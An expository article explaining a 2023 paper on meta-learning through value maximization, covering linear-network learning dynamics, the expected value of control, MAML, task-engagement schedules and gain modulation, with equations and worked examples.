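# Meta-learning strategies through value maximization: how a neural network should control its own learning

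## The problem of directing one's own learning, and the tools used to study it

Meta-learning is learning how to learn, where one process sets the conditions under which another process learns. A musician deciding how to divide the week between scales and new pieces faces this kind of problem, as does an engineer choosing a neural network's learning rate, which controls how far the network's weights move after each error. These choices are hard because effort put into learning lowers the learner's reward now but raises the reward it can collect later. How much effort is worthwhile, on what and when, therefore depends on how the learning will go.

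Rodrigo Carrasco-Davis, Javier Masís and Andrew Saxe expressed this trade-off as an optimization problem in "Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks", posted in October 2023 and revised in July 2024. They asked how a learner should act to get the most reward, net of effort, over the whole learning period. They hoped the answer would help engineers judge ways of intervening in training and give neuroscientists a formal account of how brains allocate mental effort. Their *learning effort framework* gives the learner a *control signal*, g(t). This is a quantity, such as a learning rate or the attention paid to one task, that the learner can set at each moment of training and that the ordinary learning rule does not change. The best signal maximizes *value*, which is roughly performance minus a penalty for control, added up over the learning period. Finding it requires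 predicting how learning would unfold under every candidate signal, which takes a great deal of computation for large modern networks.

### Why the full problem is usually out of reach

Meta-learning of this kind has two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the network's weights in the direction that most reduces its error. The outer loop sets the conditions for the inner loop, such as the starting weights, the learning rate or the order of the tasks. For example, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses an outer loop to decide how much each training example counts, so that the trained model does well on a small, carefully chosen target dataset.

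If the outer loop also uses gradients, it has to compute how a small change in its setting would alter the result of training. The learning rate at step 10 affects the weights at step 11, and through them every later update, so the derivative has to be calculated back through all of those steps. Standard differentiation software does this by storing the intermediate results of every operation along the way. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would take terabytes of storage even for a toy run on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

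A common way to save memory is to look only a few steps ahead. According to the *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), most methods that differentiate through a learning process cover tens of iterations, while solving the problem from scratch may take 100,000 to more than a million. An outer loop that looks such a short way ahead favours settings that bring quick gains, and *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) attributes poor results on problems that need longer training to this bias. The bias is especially harmful when the question is how much effort to make now for a later reward.

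The technical limit has moved since 2023. Engstrom and colleagues save a few checkpoints and re-run stretches of training from them whenever the backward pass needs a missing state. Storage then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the method computes exact gradients for models with billions of parameters over thousands of steps. For standard training routines, however, the gradient was often infinite or uninformative, and the team had to redesign the routines so that the result of training varied smoothly with the settings. Driss and colleagues build on this work but still call the full outer problem "computationally infeasible". They approximate it, differentiating either through a whole run or through a tenth or a twentieth of one at a time. Performance fell significantly when they cut the run into segments only a few steps long, which is fairly direct evidence that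 a short horizon hurts performance.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues simplified the learner instead of the outer problem. In their setup, the control signal can change at every step, and the score counts performance at all of them.

### A network whose learning follows an equation

Most of their experiments use a two-layer linear network,

Ŷ = W₂W₁X.

Here X is a list of input numbers, W₁ is the matrix of weights from the input to a hidden layer, W₂ is the matrix of weights from the hidden layer to the output, and Ŷ is the network's prediction of the correct output Y. A linear network lacks the nonlinear function that practical networks apply between layers, so it can represent only what the single matrix W₂W₁ can.

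Depth changes how a linear network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, showed that the weights of a deep linear network follow nonlinear equations during training, with long plateaus and sudden improvements like those of nonlinear networks. Theorists still use the model for this reason. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes it as a tractable way to study how depth in particular influences learning.

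The equations come from the ordinary learning rule in a few steps. After one example, gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by

ΔW₁ = α W₂ᵀ (Y − Ŷ) Xᵀ

ΔW₂ = α (Y − Ŷ) (W₁X)ᵀ

where α is the learning rate and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Substituting W₂W₁X for Ŷ leaves the data in only two places, the products YXᵀ and XXᵀ. If α is small, the weights hardly move while many examples go by, so one can replace each product by its average over the dataset. Call these averages Σyx, which records how outputs go with inputs, and Σx, which records how inputs go with one another. Letting α shrink towards zero turns the sequence of small steps into a smooth curve. This limit is *gradient flow*, and in it the weights obey

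τw dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ (Σyx − W₂W₁Σx)

τw dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σx) W₁ᵀ

where τw sets the time scale. (Carrasco-Davis and colleagues add a term for weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero.) The bracket is the part of the input–output relation that the network has yet to learn.

The starting weights and the two matrices determine the average course of learning, so two datasets with the same Σyx and Σx produce the same course from the same starting weights, however much their individual examples differ. Computing the error along the way also requires the variance of the correct outputs, which has no effect on the weights. A whole training run can therefore be replaced by a calculation with small matrices that is quick enough to repeat many times with different control signals. For MNIST, the authors shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels and estimated the matrices from the training set.

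The approximation requires a learning rate far below 1/(s₁P), where P is the number of examples and s₁ measures the strongest pattern in the data. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derive this condition in the *Supplementary Information* to a later paper. A stronger pattern or a larger dataset therefore requires a smaller learning rate.

### Learning in stages

One of the datasets in the 2023 paper shows the peculiar timing of this kind of learning especially well. It has four items and seven features in a hierarchy of three levels. The matrix comes from earlier work on how children acquire concepts, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, and with labels in the style of that work it looks like this:

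| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network receives an item's name and must produce that item's column of features. Each item has its own input unit, so the inputs have no similarities (Σx is the identity matrix), and everything the network can learn is in Σyx.

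The singular value decomposition splits Σyx into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s, its singular value. One mode captures what all four items share (s = √7), and another separates animals from plants (s = √3). The remaining two separate canary from salmon and oak from rose (s = 1 for each). Broader patterns are stronger because they involve more items and more features.

Now let a be the strength with which the network has so far learned a given mode. Each layer's change is multiplied by the weights of the other layer, and if the two layers start out small and equal, the matrix equations reduce to one line per mode:

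τw da/dt = 2a (s − a).

The factor (s − a) is what remains to be learned. The factor a is the one that depth contributes: a mode that the network barely represents also barely grows. From a small start a₀, the strength rises exponentially at a rate proportional to s, is invisible for a long while, then shoots up and levels off at s. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s e^(2st/τw) / (e^(2st/τw) − 1 + s/a₀),

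and the time to learn a mode is proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor. Putting the dataset's singular values into the formula gives these times, in units of τw:

| Pattern | s | Half learned, from a₀ = 10⁻⁴ | Half learned, from a₀ = 10⁻⁸ | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 2.65 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Canary or salmon, oak or rose | 1.00 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

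Smaller starting weights delay every mode, the weak ones most, but each rise takes as long as before, so the gaps between rises widen into plateaus. This produces stage-wise learning. The squared error over the whole table of features falls from 12 to 5 when the network has learned the common pattern, to 2 when it can separate animals from plants, and to 0 when it has learned the individual items. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues start their weights at about 10⁻⁴ on this dataset, which makes a₀ roughly 10⁻⁸, and their uncontrolled network shows the steps clearly. Because the reward arrives in jumps, the timing of a learner's effort matters as well as the amount.

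A single-layer network follows τw da/dt = s − a, without the extra factor of a, so every mode approaches its final value at the same exponential rate and learning has no distinct stages.

Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. Once the network has learned what the four items share and that a salmon is an animal, it predicts "can fly" for the salmon at a strength of 0.5, because half of the animals in its training set can fly. The prediction falls to zero only when the network learns to tell the salmon from the canary. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli compare this with young children who say that worms have bones, a belief they could hardly have learned from experience.

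In the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with a common nonlinearity (the tanh function) on 32 items with a hierarchy of features. Its learning curves stayed reasonably close to the linear formula, but they warned that the agreement probably depends on the problem. The formula also assumes unrelated inputs and a network that starts with almost no knowledge; a network that already knows a good deal can learn very differently. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues rely less on these assumptions because they step the matrix equations forward numerically. The S-shaped solution explains why the stages occur, but their method does not need it. Their method does need the network to be linear, or close to it.

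### The expected value of control

The other half of the paper's background comes from neuroscience. People use cognitive control to pursue a goal despite distraction or habit. In the Stroop task, the textbook example, a person shown the word GREEN in red ink finds it hard to say "red", because reading the word is automatic and naming the ink takes control. In *The expected value of control*, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) proposed that the brain decides how to use control by a cost-benefit calculation. Their theory is called EVC.

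On this account, the brain chooses both what to control (naming the ink or reading the word) and how intensely. It picks the option with the highest net value, which is the expected payoff minus the cost of control. The expected payoff weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and includes discounted rewards from the situations that the outcome leads to. The cost rises with intensity, so control should be only as strong as the task requires, and larger rewards should increase it. Behavioural evidence supports the cost term. Within limits, people put off goals and even give up rewards to avoid tasks that demand control. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues show that the value in their framework equals this net value under certain conditions, and they add an explicit account of how control changes later learning.

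EVC theory also proposes that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, chooses the control signal. The region would monitor conflict, errors and rewards, work out which signal is worth most, and pass that choice to the lateral prefrontal cortex and related structures, which carry it out. Shenhav and colleagues cite a study of patients who had part of the region surgically destroyed. Before the operation, single neurons there responded to conflict in a Stroop-like task, and afterwards the patients no longer showed the usual adjustment from one difficult trial to the next.

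Other evidence is harder to interpret. In brain scans, the region is more active on a difficult trial after an easy one than after another difficult one, while single neurons showed the opposite pattern. Shenhav and colleagues interpret the scans as reflecting monitoring and the neurons as reflecting the choice of a signal, but they leave open why each method would detect only one of the two. Because the theory can accommodate both results, neither result supports it much. Shenhav and co-authors (2016) later acknowledged in *Nature Neuroscience* that the region's function had been debated for decades. But the mathematics of the learning effort framework requires only the cost-benefit calculation, which could hold even if the anatomical claim is wrong.

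## How the value of a learning strategy is defined and maximized

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues score a control signal with a single number, the value of the whole learning period:

V = ∫₀ᵀ γᵗ [η P(t) − C(g(t))] dt.

Training runs from time 0 to time T. P(t) is the learner's performance at time t, usually the negative of the average loss, so a smaller loss means better performance. The constant η converts performance into reward, and C(g(t)) is the cost of the control g(t) used at time t. The bracketed expression is therefore the net reward per unit of time. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, unless γ = 1, when rewards at all times count equally.

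V counts performance throughout training, whereas engineers usually judge a training method by how well the finished model performs. If two learners end with the same error at the same cost, the one that reached that error sooner has the higher value because it performed well for longer. When the cost has the form βg², as in the simplest experiment, only the ratio of η to β affects the best signal, so doubling the reward for performance (η) has the same effect on the signal as halving the cost of control (β).

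### Climbing the gradient of value

The search for the best signal works by repeated calculation:

1. Guess a value of g for every time step.
2. Solve the learning equations from the initial weights to the end of training.
3. Compute performance and cost at each step, and add them up to get V.
4. Work out how a small change in g at each step would alter V, and move every value of g slightly in the direction that raises V.
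5. Go back to step 2 with the new signal and the same initial weights.

Step 4 is gradient ascent,

gₖ₊₁(t) = gₖ(t) + α_g dV/dg(t),

where k counts the rounds and α_g sets the size of the move. Gradient ascent follows the local slope, so it can stop at a signal that beats its neighbours without being the best of all. The authors accordingly describe the result as approximately optimal.

The derivative in step 4 has two parts. If L is the average loss, w the weights and δt the length of a time step, then for the control at step j

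dV/dg(tⱼ) = −δt γ^(tⱼ) [η ∂L(tⱼ)/∂g(tⱼ) + ∂C/∂g(tⱼ)] − Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ⱼ₎ δt γ^(tᵢ) η [∂L(tᵢ)/∂w(tᵢ)] [∂w(tᵢ)/∂g(tⱼ)].

The first part is the immediate effect of control at step j, which includes its cost and any change in the network's output at that step. The sum is the future effect, since control at step j also changes the weights, which affect each later loss. A learning rate doesn't change the output at the step where it is applied, so its only immediate effect is its cost, and any benefit from raising it must come from the sum. A gain multiplies the weights, so it has both immediate and future effects.

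As γ approaches 0, the sum vanishes and the learner maximizes its net reward at each moment. At exactly γ = 0, only the first instant counts, because the method plans the whole control signal at the start, and the best plan is to use no control. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent with γ = 0 makes a new decision at every step and still maximizes the reward for that step.

### What the control cost is for

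A cost rules out the trivial answers that some versions of the problem would otherwise have. If the control signal is the learning rate of a single neuron, for example, the best choice without a cost is a rate so high that the weight reaches its final value in one step.

The cost is less necessary for gain, because a very large gain would speed up learning but also distort the network's current output. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues removed both the cost and the limits on gain in one of their two-layer networks. They report that the best signal kept its general shape but became more concentrated in time and less smooth.

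The cost also represents mental effort. The paper takes no position on where the feeling of effort comes from, but it lists several possible explanations, including the lost opportunity to do something else and a bottleneck in how much the brain can process at once. The form of the cost is therefore a modelling choice, and it strongly affects the best signal in the experiments on dividing attention among tasks.

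### A single neuron, worked through

The simplest learner in the paper is one neuron with one weight. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its input x comes from a bell curve centred on μ if the label is +1 and on −μ if it is −1. The standard deviation σ determines how much the two curves overlap, and so how hard it is to predict the label. The neuron's prediction is

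ŷ = x w (1 + g),

so the control signal g is a gain, and the neuron behaves as if its weight were w(1 + g). Call this the effective weight. Gradient descent changes w according to

τw dw/dt = μ(1 + g) − w [(μ² + σ²)(1 + g)² + λ],

where λ is the strength of weight decay. The cost is βg², and the baseline has g = 0 throughout.

The paper sets μ = 2, σ = 1, λ = 0.1, β = 0.3, η = 1 and τw = 1, with g between 0 and 0.5. With these settings, the reasoning is simple enough to check by hand. The figures in the next three paragraphs follow from the paper's equations and settings if the weight starts at zero, but do not appear in the paper.

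At the start, the effective weight grows at a rate of 2(1 + g)², which is 2 per unit of time without control and 4.5 at full gain. Full gain has a cost of 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075 per unit of time. The prediction error is smallest when the effective weight is μ/(μ² + σ²) = 0.4, which would reduce the prediction loss from 0.5 to 0.1. The gain multiplies a weight of zero at first, so it cannot improve the first prediction, and its entire benefit at that moment comes from the future part of the gradient.

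The paper gives the training period as 600 in arbitrary units. If these are updates of size 0.001, the neuron's learning rate, then training lasts 0.6 units of time in the equation. Holding the gain constant for that long gives these totals (discounting at the paper's γ of 0.99 changes them by less than 1%):

| Constant gain | Initial growth of effective weight | Accumulated loss | Accumulated control cost | Sum |
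|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.103 | 0 | 0.103 |
| 0.15 | 2.6 | 0.093 | 0.004 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.125 |

Value is the negative of the sum, so the smallest sum is best. A modest gain is better than no gain, but full gain for the whole period is worse than none, because the cost continues after there is little left to learn. Dropping full gain abruptly would not be ideal either, because w settles at about 0.26 under full gain, and removing the gain would reduce the effective weight from 0.40 to 0.26. A gradual decline gives ordinary learning time to compensate by raising w.

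The signal that Carrasco-Davis and colleagues computed fits this reasoning. It is strongest at the start and declines as the neuron learns. Compared with the baseline, net reward is lower at first and higher later, and the loss falls faster.

They then varied the settings one at a time. Raising γ from 10⁻⁸ to 1 increased the amount of control, since later rewards could then offset more of its early cost. The lower end of that range is less extreme than it looks, because if training does last 0.6 units of time, a γ of 10⁻⁸ halves the weight of future reward about every 38 updates. Raising β reduced control. Even at β = 0, control did not grow without limit, which they attribute to the harm a large gain does to a trained neuron's output. The cap of 0.5 would have prevented unlimited growth anyway, so the two-layer network without a cap is better evidence for their explanation.

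More noise also led to less control. At σ = 1, learning can remove four fifths of the initial prediction loss, but at σ = 5 it can only lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.43. Learning faster then brings little benefit, while the penalty for control stays the same. Stronger weight decay left the overall amount of control about the same but made it last longer, because the gain can replace a large weight that decay would shrink.

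### MAML as a special case

Changing what the control signal stands for turns the same formula into other meta-learning methods. The best known of these is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed for learning new tasks from very few examples. MAML searches for starting weights θ from which a network can learn any of a family of tasks in one or a few gradient steps. With a single step, it minimizes

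Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)),

the total loss over the tasks i after one update on each, always starting from θ.

To express MAML in the learning effort framework, the starting weights become the control signal, which is set once instead of at every moment. Performance is minus the total loss over the tasks. With η and γ equal to 1 and no control cost, counting performance only after the first update makes V equal to minus the MAML objective. Adding up performance over more updates gives multi-step MAML, where the look-ahead is the number of updates counted.

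Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used this equivalence to measure the effect of looking only one step ahead. Their learner was a two-layer linear network with 40 hidden units, and each of its five tasks was to tell apart one pair of MNIST digits (0 and 1, 7 and 1, 8 and 9, 3 and 8, 5 and 3). They optimized the starting weights with look-aheads from 1 to 340 updates. They then trained the network from each set of starting weights for 8,000 updates on each task and added up the loss over those updates.

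Longer look-aheads produced faster learning over the 8,000 updates, and adding only a few steps gave a large improvement. The loss after a single update, which one-step MAML minimizes, fell as the look-ahead grew to about 180 updates, then rose. Look-aheads beyond that point trade worse immediate performance for faster learning later.

The initial fall is stranger, because it means the one-step search missed starting weights that give a lower one-step loss. This is consistent with the optimization records, in which the one-step search levelled off after a few rounds, while searches with a longer look-ahead got past that plateau, and did so sooner the further they looked. The paper suggests that the gradient over several updates carries information about later learning that leads to better starting weights. So a modest look-ahead helps here by making the search easier, even when only the one-step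 loss matters. Restarting the one-step search from the weights that a longer look-ahead found would test this directly.

Performance over 8,000 updates may not be a fair test of MAML. In their image-classification experiments, Finn and colleagues trained MAML with one to five updates in view and tested it after three to ten, with one or five examples per class. There is no reason to expect a method built for that purpose to do well on total loss over thousands of updates. Some of the advantage of a longer look-ahead comes from optimizing more of what the test measures, though even 340 updates is only about 4% of the evaluation period. The digit test also omits much of what makes MAML's usual job difficult. It evaluates the starting weights on the same five tasks used to optimize them, whereas few-shot tests normally use new tasks. Its learning equations use averages over the whole training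 set, so the network never has to generalize from a handful of examples.

Still, later performance has some relevance to MAML. Finn and colleagues presented continued improvement as a strength of their method. When they tested it on fitting sine waves from five points, the error fell from 0.67 after one update to 0.35 after ten, although they had trained the model to perform well after just one. The objection to the measure also doesn't apply to the fall in one-step loss, because there a longer look-ahead does better by MAML's own criterion. The digit test is good evidence that a one-step search can get stuck, but it does little to show that MAML does its intended job badly.

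### Meta-learning without a control signal

The framework requires at least one quantity that the ordinary learning rule does not change. Some systems learn to learn without one. For example, a network with memory can train on many related tasks and then learn a new task from a few examples while its weights stay fixed. Training adjusts all of its weights, and the ability to learn emerges from the variety of tasks. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not explicitly describe this kind of meta-learning. They think an extension is possible, but expect the framework to be most useful where a separate set of parameters has its own outer objective.

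Such systems can also differ in when they learn each part of a problem. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, trained LSTMs, a type of network with an internal memory, on a long series of regression problems, with 20 examples of each. He then froze their weights and tested how they learned new problems. He also trained two-layer linear networks by gradient descent on one problem each. Those networks learned in stages, and a pattern whose singular value was 50 times smaller than another's took about nine times as long to learn. The LSTMs took only 1.05 times as long and learned all the patterns almost together, as an ideal statistical learner would. An LSTM trained on just one problem also learned in stages, which shows that the difference came from the training and not the architecture. However, the LSTMs increasingly failed to learn the full strength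 of patterns that were stronger than nearly all those in the training problems.

The outer training in this experiment minimized the average error over each run of 20 examples, which is much like maximizing V with no discounting and no control cost. But the outer training produced the learning rule itself, whereas the learning effort framework takes the rule as given and adjusts something outside it. The plateaus that a control signal can shorten are therefore a feature of gradient descent on an unfamiliar problem. A learner with good expectations about the task may have no plateaus to shorten, so advice about when to make an effort would have to change.

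### Planning with the answer in hand

The main objection to the framework is that it assumes too much knowledge. The method fixes the control signal for the whole training period before learning begins (open-loop control), which requires the starting weights, the length of training and the task's statistics, Σyx and Σx. For a linear network without weight decay, those two matrices already determine the best map from inputs to outputs, Σyx Σx⁻¹. In the single-neuron example, the best effective weight of 0.4 likewise follows directly from μ and σ. A learner that knew enough to compute the plan could therefore skip the learning. The method also runs through the same training period hundreds of times (700 for the neuron) before producing the final signal.

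Carrasco-Davis and colleagues defend the calculation as an ideal. Their learner is so simple that they can solve the outer problem in full, even with a separate control value for every weight at every training step. Comparing an approximation with this full solution can then show what the approximation loses. The MAML test makes such a comparison, and its finding about short look-aheads agrees with what Driss and colleagues later saw when they cut training runs into very short segments.

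Related work gives the defence some further support, because it suggests that an ideal computed for a simple model can match good practice. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) also applies control theory to simplified models of training, and the schedules it derives consistently beat standard rules of thumb. One of these schedules is for dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. It delays dropout until the network has picked up the main signal, which matches schedules that practitioners had already proposed from experience.

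The defence is weaker if the framework is meant to describe how an animal or a working system chooses its effort, since neither knows the task's statistics in advance. Choosing effort without them requires closed-loop control, which responds to what the learner observes as it learns. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) derives such a rule for the learning rate, based on the learner's current performance and an estimate of its final performance.

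## Which tasks to learn when, and which weights to amplify

A learner with several tasks has to decide how much to learn from each of them at each moment. To study this choice, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues gave every task an *engagement coefficient* ψ, a control signal that scales how strongly the network learns from that task. With three tasks, gradient descent reduces the training loss

ψ₁L₁ + ψ₂L₂ + ψ₃L₃,

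while the performance that counts towards value remains

P = −(L₁ + L₂ + L₃).

The performance measure has to exclude the coefficients, because otherwise the learner could set them all to zero and get a perfect score without learning anything.

### Three ways to pay for engagement

The best division of effort depends on what the learner has to pay for, and the authors tried three rules:

| Rule | Control cost | Range of each ψ | What is costly |
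|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | β Σ(ψ − 1)² | 0 to 2 | Any departure from ordinary learning |
| Active | β Σψ² | 0 to 1 | Any learning at all |
| Vector | β (Σψ² − Ψ)² | 0 to 2 | Any change in the total amount of engagement, Ψ |

The three tasks were to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 from 1, 7 from 1, and 8 from 9. The paper ranks them from easy to hard by the lowest loss a linear classifier can reach on each pair, which is 0.02, 0.036 and 0.055 respectively. The network received one image from each pair at once and had a separate output for each task, but the tasks shared its 20 hidden units. Training lasted 13,000 updates, and the baseline kept every coefficient at 1, which incurred no penalty.

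Under all three rules, the best signal emphasized the easiest pair first and the hardest last, but never dropped a pair completely. The attentive learner raised all three coefficients above 1 and reached a lower loss than the baseline. The active learner, which could never learn faster than the baseline, came close to the baseline's loss without fully engaging in every task all the time.

The attentive learner's advantage is hard to interpret because its lower loss reflects both better ordering and faster learning. The learner can double every coefficient, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The vector rule is a cleaner test of ordering because a learner with a fixed total can emphasize one pair only by giving another less weight. The easy-to-hard order appeared under that rule too. However, three tasks have only six possible orders, and all five training runs behind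 these results used the same three pairs.

One reason to start with easy tasks is that the value formula counts performance throughout training. Suppose a learner can work on only one task at a time and loses one unit of reward per hour for each task it has not yet mastered. One task takes an hour to master and the other takes three. The learner loses 5 units if it starts with the short task (2 in the first hour and 1 in each of the next three) and 7 if it starts with the long one. Either way, it has mastered both tasks after four hours, so a score based only on the final result would be the same for both orders.

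The authors suggest that the learner keeps some engagement in every pair to avoid forgetting, since learning one task can disturb the hidden units that another task uses. This is plausible, but the cost rules alone could produce the same behaviour. Under the attentive rule, lowering a coefficient below 1 adds to the cost and slows learning. Under the active and vector rules, the cost depends on the square of each coefficient, so a little engagement adds very little to the cost and is worthwhile whenever there is anything left to learn. Telling these explanations apart would require a network in which the tasks share no hidden units.

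### Ten digits and a hierarchy

The same idea applies within a single classification problem, where a coefficient φ for each category multiplies the error at that category's output. The cost was again the vector kind, with a total equal to the number of categories and a β of 5 instead of 0.1, so more emphasis on some categories meant less on others.

The cost makes this a stronger test of ordering. The coefficient multiplies the error before squaring, so the strength of learning depends on φ². The cost holds the sum of these squares near its baseline value, where every φ is 1. The overall strength of learning therefore stays about the same, and the lower reported loss must come mainly from how the learner distributes that strength over categories and time.

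For all ten MNIST digits, the order in which the learner emphasized them was consistent from run to run. The authors compared it with a ranking by linear separability, which averages the lowest loss a linear classifier can reach when it tells a digit from each of the others:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasized by the learner | 0 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
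| Easiest to separate | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

They call the two orders roughly the same. The rank correlation, calculated from the two lists, is about 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), and no digit's position differs by more than two places. Easy digits received a high coefficient briefly, early on. Hard digits had a lower peak coefficient, but the learner stayed engaged with them for longer.

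On a four-level version of the hierarchical dataset, the coefficients grouped by feature level. Features near the top of the hierarchy, which many items share, received more engagement and received it earlier. An uncontrolled network also learns the broad distinctions first, so the best signal strengthens the natural order of learning.

The authors then checked whether these coefficients were useful in ordinary training. They trained the network on MNIST by gradient descent with no control signal, but let the coefficients set the mix of digits in each batch:

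number of images of digit c = φ_c × B / C,

where B is the batch size, 256, and C is the number of digits, 10. A coefficient of 1 puts about 26 images of a digit into the batch, and a coefficient of 2 about 51. This schedule gave better results than drawing all the digits equally often. The authors measured the loss both on the changing batches and on balanced ones. The balanced measure is the fair one, because a batch full of easy digits has a low loss whether or not the network has learned more.

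The batch check is informative because changing the mix is only a rough substitute for the original control. A coefficient in the original experiment scales the error at one output for every image, including images of other digits, whereas changing the mix alters how often the network sees one digit, which affects all ten outputs. The order stayed the same despite this difference. It also didn't depend on extra data, because coefficients whose squares add up to 10 cannot add up to more than 10, so the batches were no larger than usual. But the network was still linear, and the schedule came from the statistics of the same dataset.

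### Amplifying individual weights

Engagement coefficients act on whole tasks or categories. Gain modulation is much finer, because every weight W has its own control signal G, and the network behaves as if the weight were

(1 + G) × W.

The authors chose this form of control partly because some neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of brain circuits, seem to work this way. They kept G between −0.5 and 0.5, so control could at most halve a weight or increase it by half.

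Like a learning rate, a gain changes how fast a weight learns, but a learning rate normally applies to the whole network. Unlike a learning rate, a gain also changes the network's current output and does not change the rate of weight decay. Its effect on the output can be a disadvantage. A restricted version of the MNIST experiment used one gain for each output neuron and none in the first layer. The digits came in a similar order, but the loss improved less than with engagement coefficients, which scale the error without changing the prediction.

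The first experiments applied gain modulation to one task at a time, using the digits 1 and 3, the hierarchical dataset and a small artificial dataset with two noisy inputs. Control was strongest early in training and near the times when the loss was dropping fastest. It made these drops happen earlier, so the learner gave up some net reward at the start and gained more later, as in the single-neuron example.

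On the hierarchical dataset, the controlled network skipped the plateaus between stages. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues infer that control does more than raise the learning rate, and a short calculation supports them. By their equations, a constant gain of 0.5 on every weight would make each pattern grow 2.25 times as fast, because each of the two layers contributes a factor of 1.5. The plateaus would be shorter, but they would remain. Separate gains can change the path the weights take as well as their speed.

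Control also left the network with sparser weights. A few weights grew large, roughly as many as had a noticeable gain, and many others moved closer to zero than in the baseline. Both networks still reached the best linear solution, which is possible with different weights because a network with more weights than it needs can represent the same map in many ways. The sum of the squared weights also ended up the same.

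The cost of control explains much of this pattern. In these experiments it was

exp(β × the sum of all squared gains) − 1,

with β = 0.3. A full gain of 0.5 on ten weights costs about 1.1 per unit of time, while the same gain on a hundred weights costs about 1,800. The network for the digits 1 and 3 has more than 1,300 weights, so strong control can reach only a small fraction of them. A given gain also changes the output more when the weight is large, which makes it efficient to build up a few large weights and control those. A different cost might therefore have produced a less sparse network.

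### Preparing for a change of task

The authors also trained the gain-modulated network on two tasks, switching between them every 1,800 updates. Both were versions of the artificial dataset with two inputs and two labels, but the relation between inputs and labels differed, so a solution to one was wrong for the other. Over 23,000 updates, the baseline's loss jumped after each of the 12 switches, and the baseline had to relearn each time.

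With control, the loss was lower at almost every point, and each successive task switch raised it by less. The weights that control acted on grew larger than in the baseline, and the rest shrank towards zero. A small change in the gain of a large weight changes the network's output a lot, so the network could switch tasks partly by adjusting gains and didn't have to relearn its weights as much.

Control began to rise before each switch, which reduced the jump in the loss and sped up learning afterwards. According to the paper, the network has enough spare weights to prepare for the next task without doing much worse on the present one. But this preparation requires knowing when the switch will come and what the next task will be. The method used both facts to plan control before training began. A learner could pick up a regular schedule from experience, but it could not prepare this way for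 switches at unpredictable times. The experiments did not include unannounced switches, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain.

### Beyond linear networks

These results all come from linear networks. The authors also tested one nonlinear network, which had two layers and applied tanh to its eight hidden units. Tanh leaves small inputs almost unchanged and flattens out for large ones. Unlike the linear networks, this one has no simple equations for its average learning, so the authors replaced tanh with a straight line that matches its value and slope at the average input. They computed the best gains for this approximate network, then used them while training the real one by gradient descent. The real network learned faster than it did without control.

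The approximation works best early in training because the weights start small, so the hidden units receive small inputs, for which tanh is nearly linear. It gets worse as the weights grow, but by then the learner has already used most of its control.

The test was also easy, because it used the artificial dataset, whose two inputs average zero, and tanh has a slope of 1 around zero. The approximate equations are then almost those of a linear network, apart from the constant input that the authors add to every dataset. The result shows that a plan made for a linear network can help a small nonlinear one that starts out nearly linear. Networks with large starting weights, or tasks that a linear network cannot solve, would be a harder test.

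### What other optimal schedules look like

Two later papers computed the best order of training for nonlinear networks. They rely on a different simplification, that a few summary quantities are enough to predict a network's average error when it has very many inputs. Both look for the schedule with the lowest error at the end of training, without counting performance along the way.

*Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco, 2024) studied a network that has mastered one task and has a limited time to learn another. At each moment, it can train on either task. The best schedule trained on the new task alone until the errors on the two tasks were about equal, then mixed in examples of the old one. Shuffling the order within this mixed phase made little difference, but shuffling the whole schedule gave a worse result,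 even with the same share of old examples.

The initial phase drops the old task completely, which differs from what Carrasco-Davis and colleagues found. The difference in objectives helps explain this. If only the final error counts, the learner can forget the old task for a while without penalty, provided it recovers in time, but if performance counts throughout, its score drops whenever it forgets. The type of control also matters, because the network in the 2024 paper trains on one task at a time, whereas an engagement coefficient can take any value in its range.

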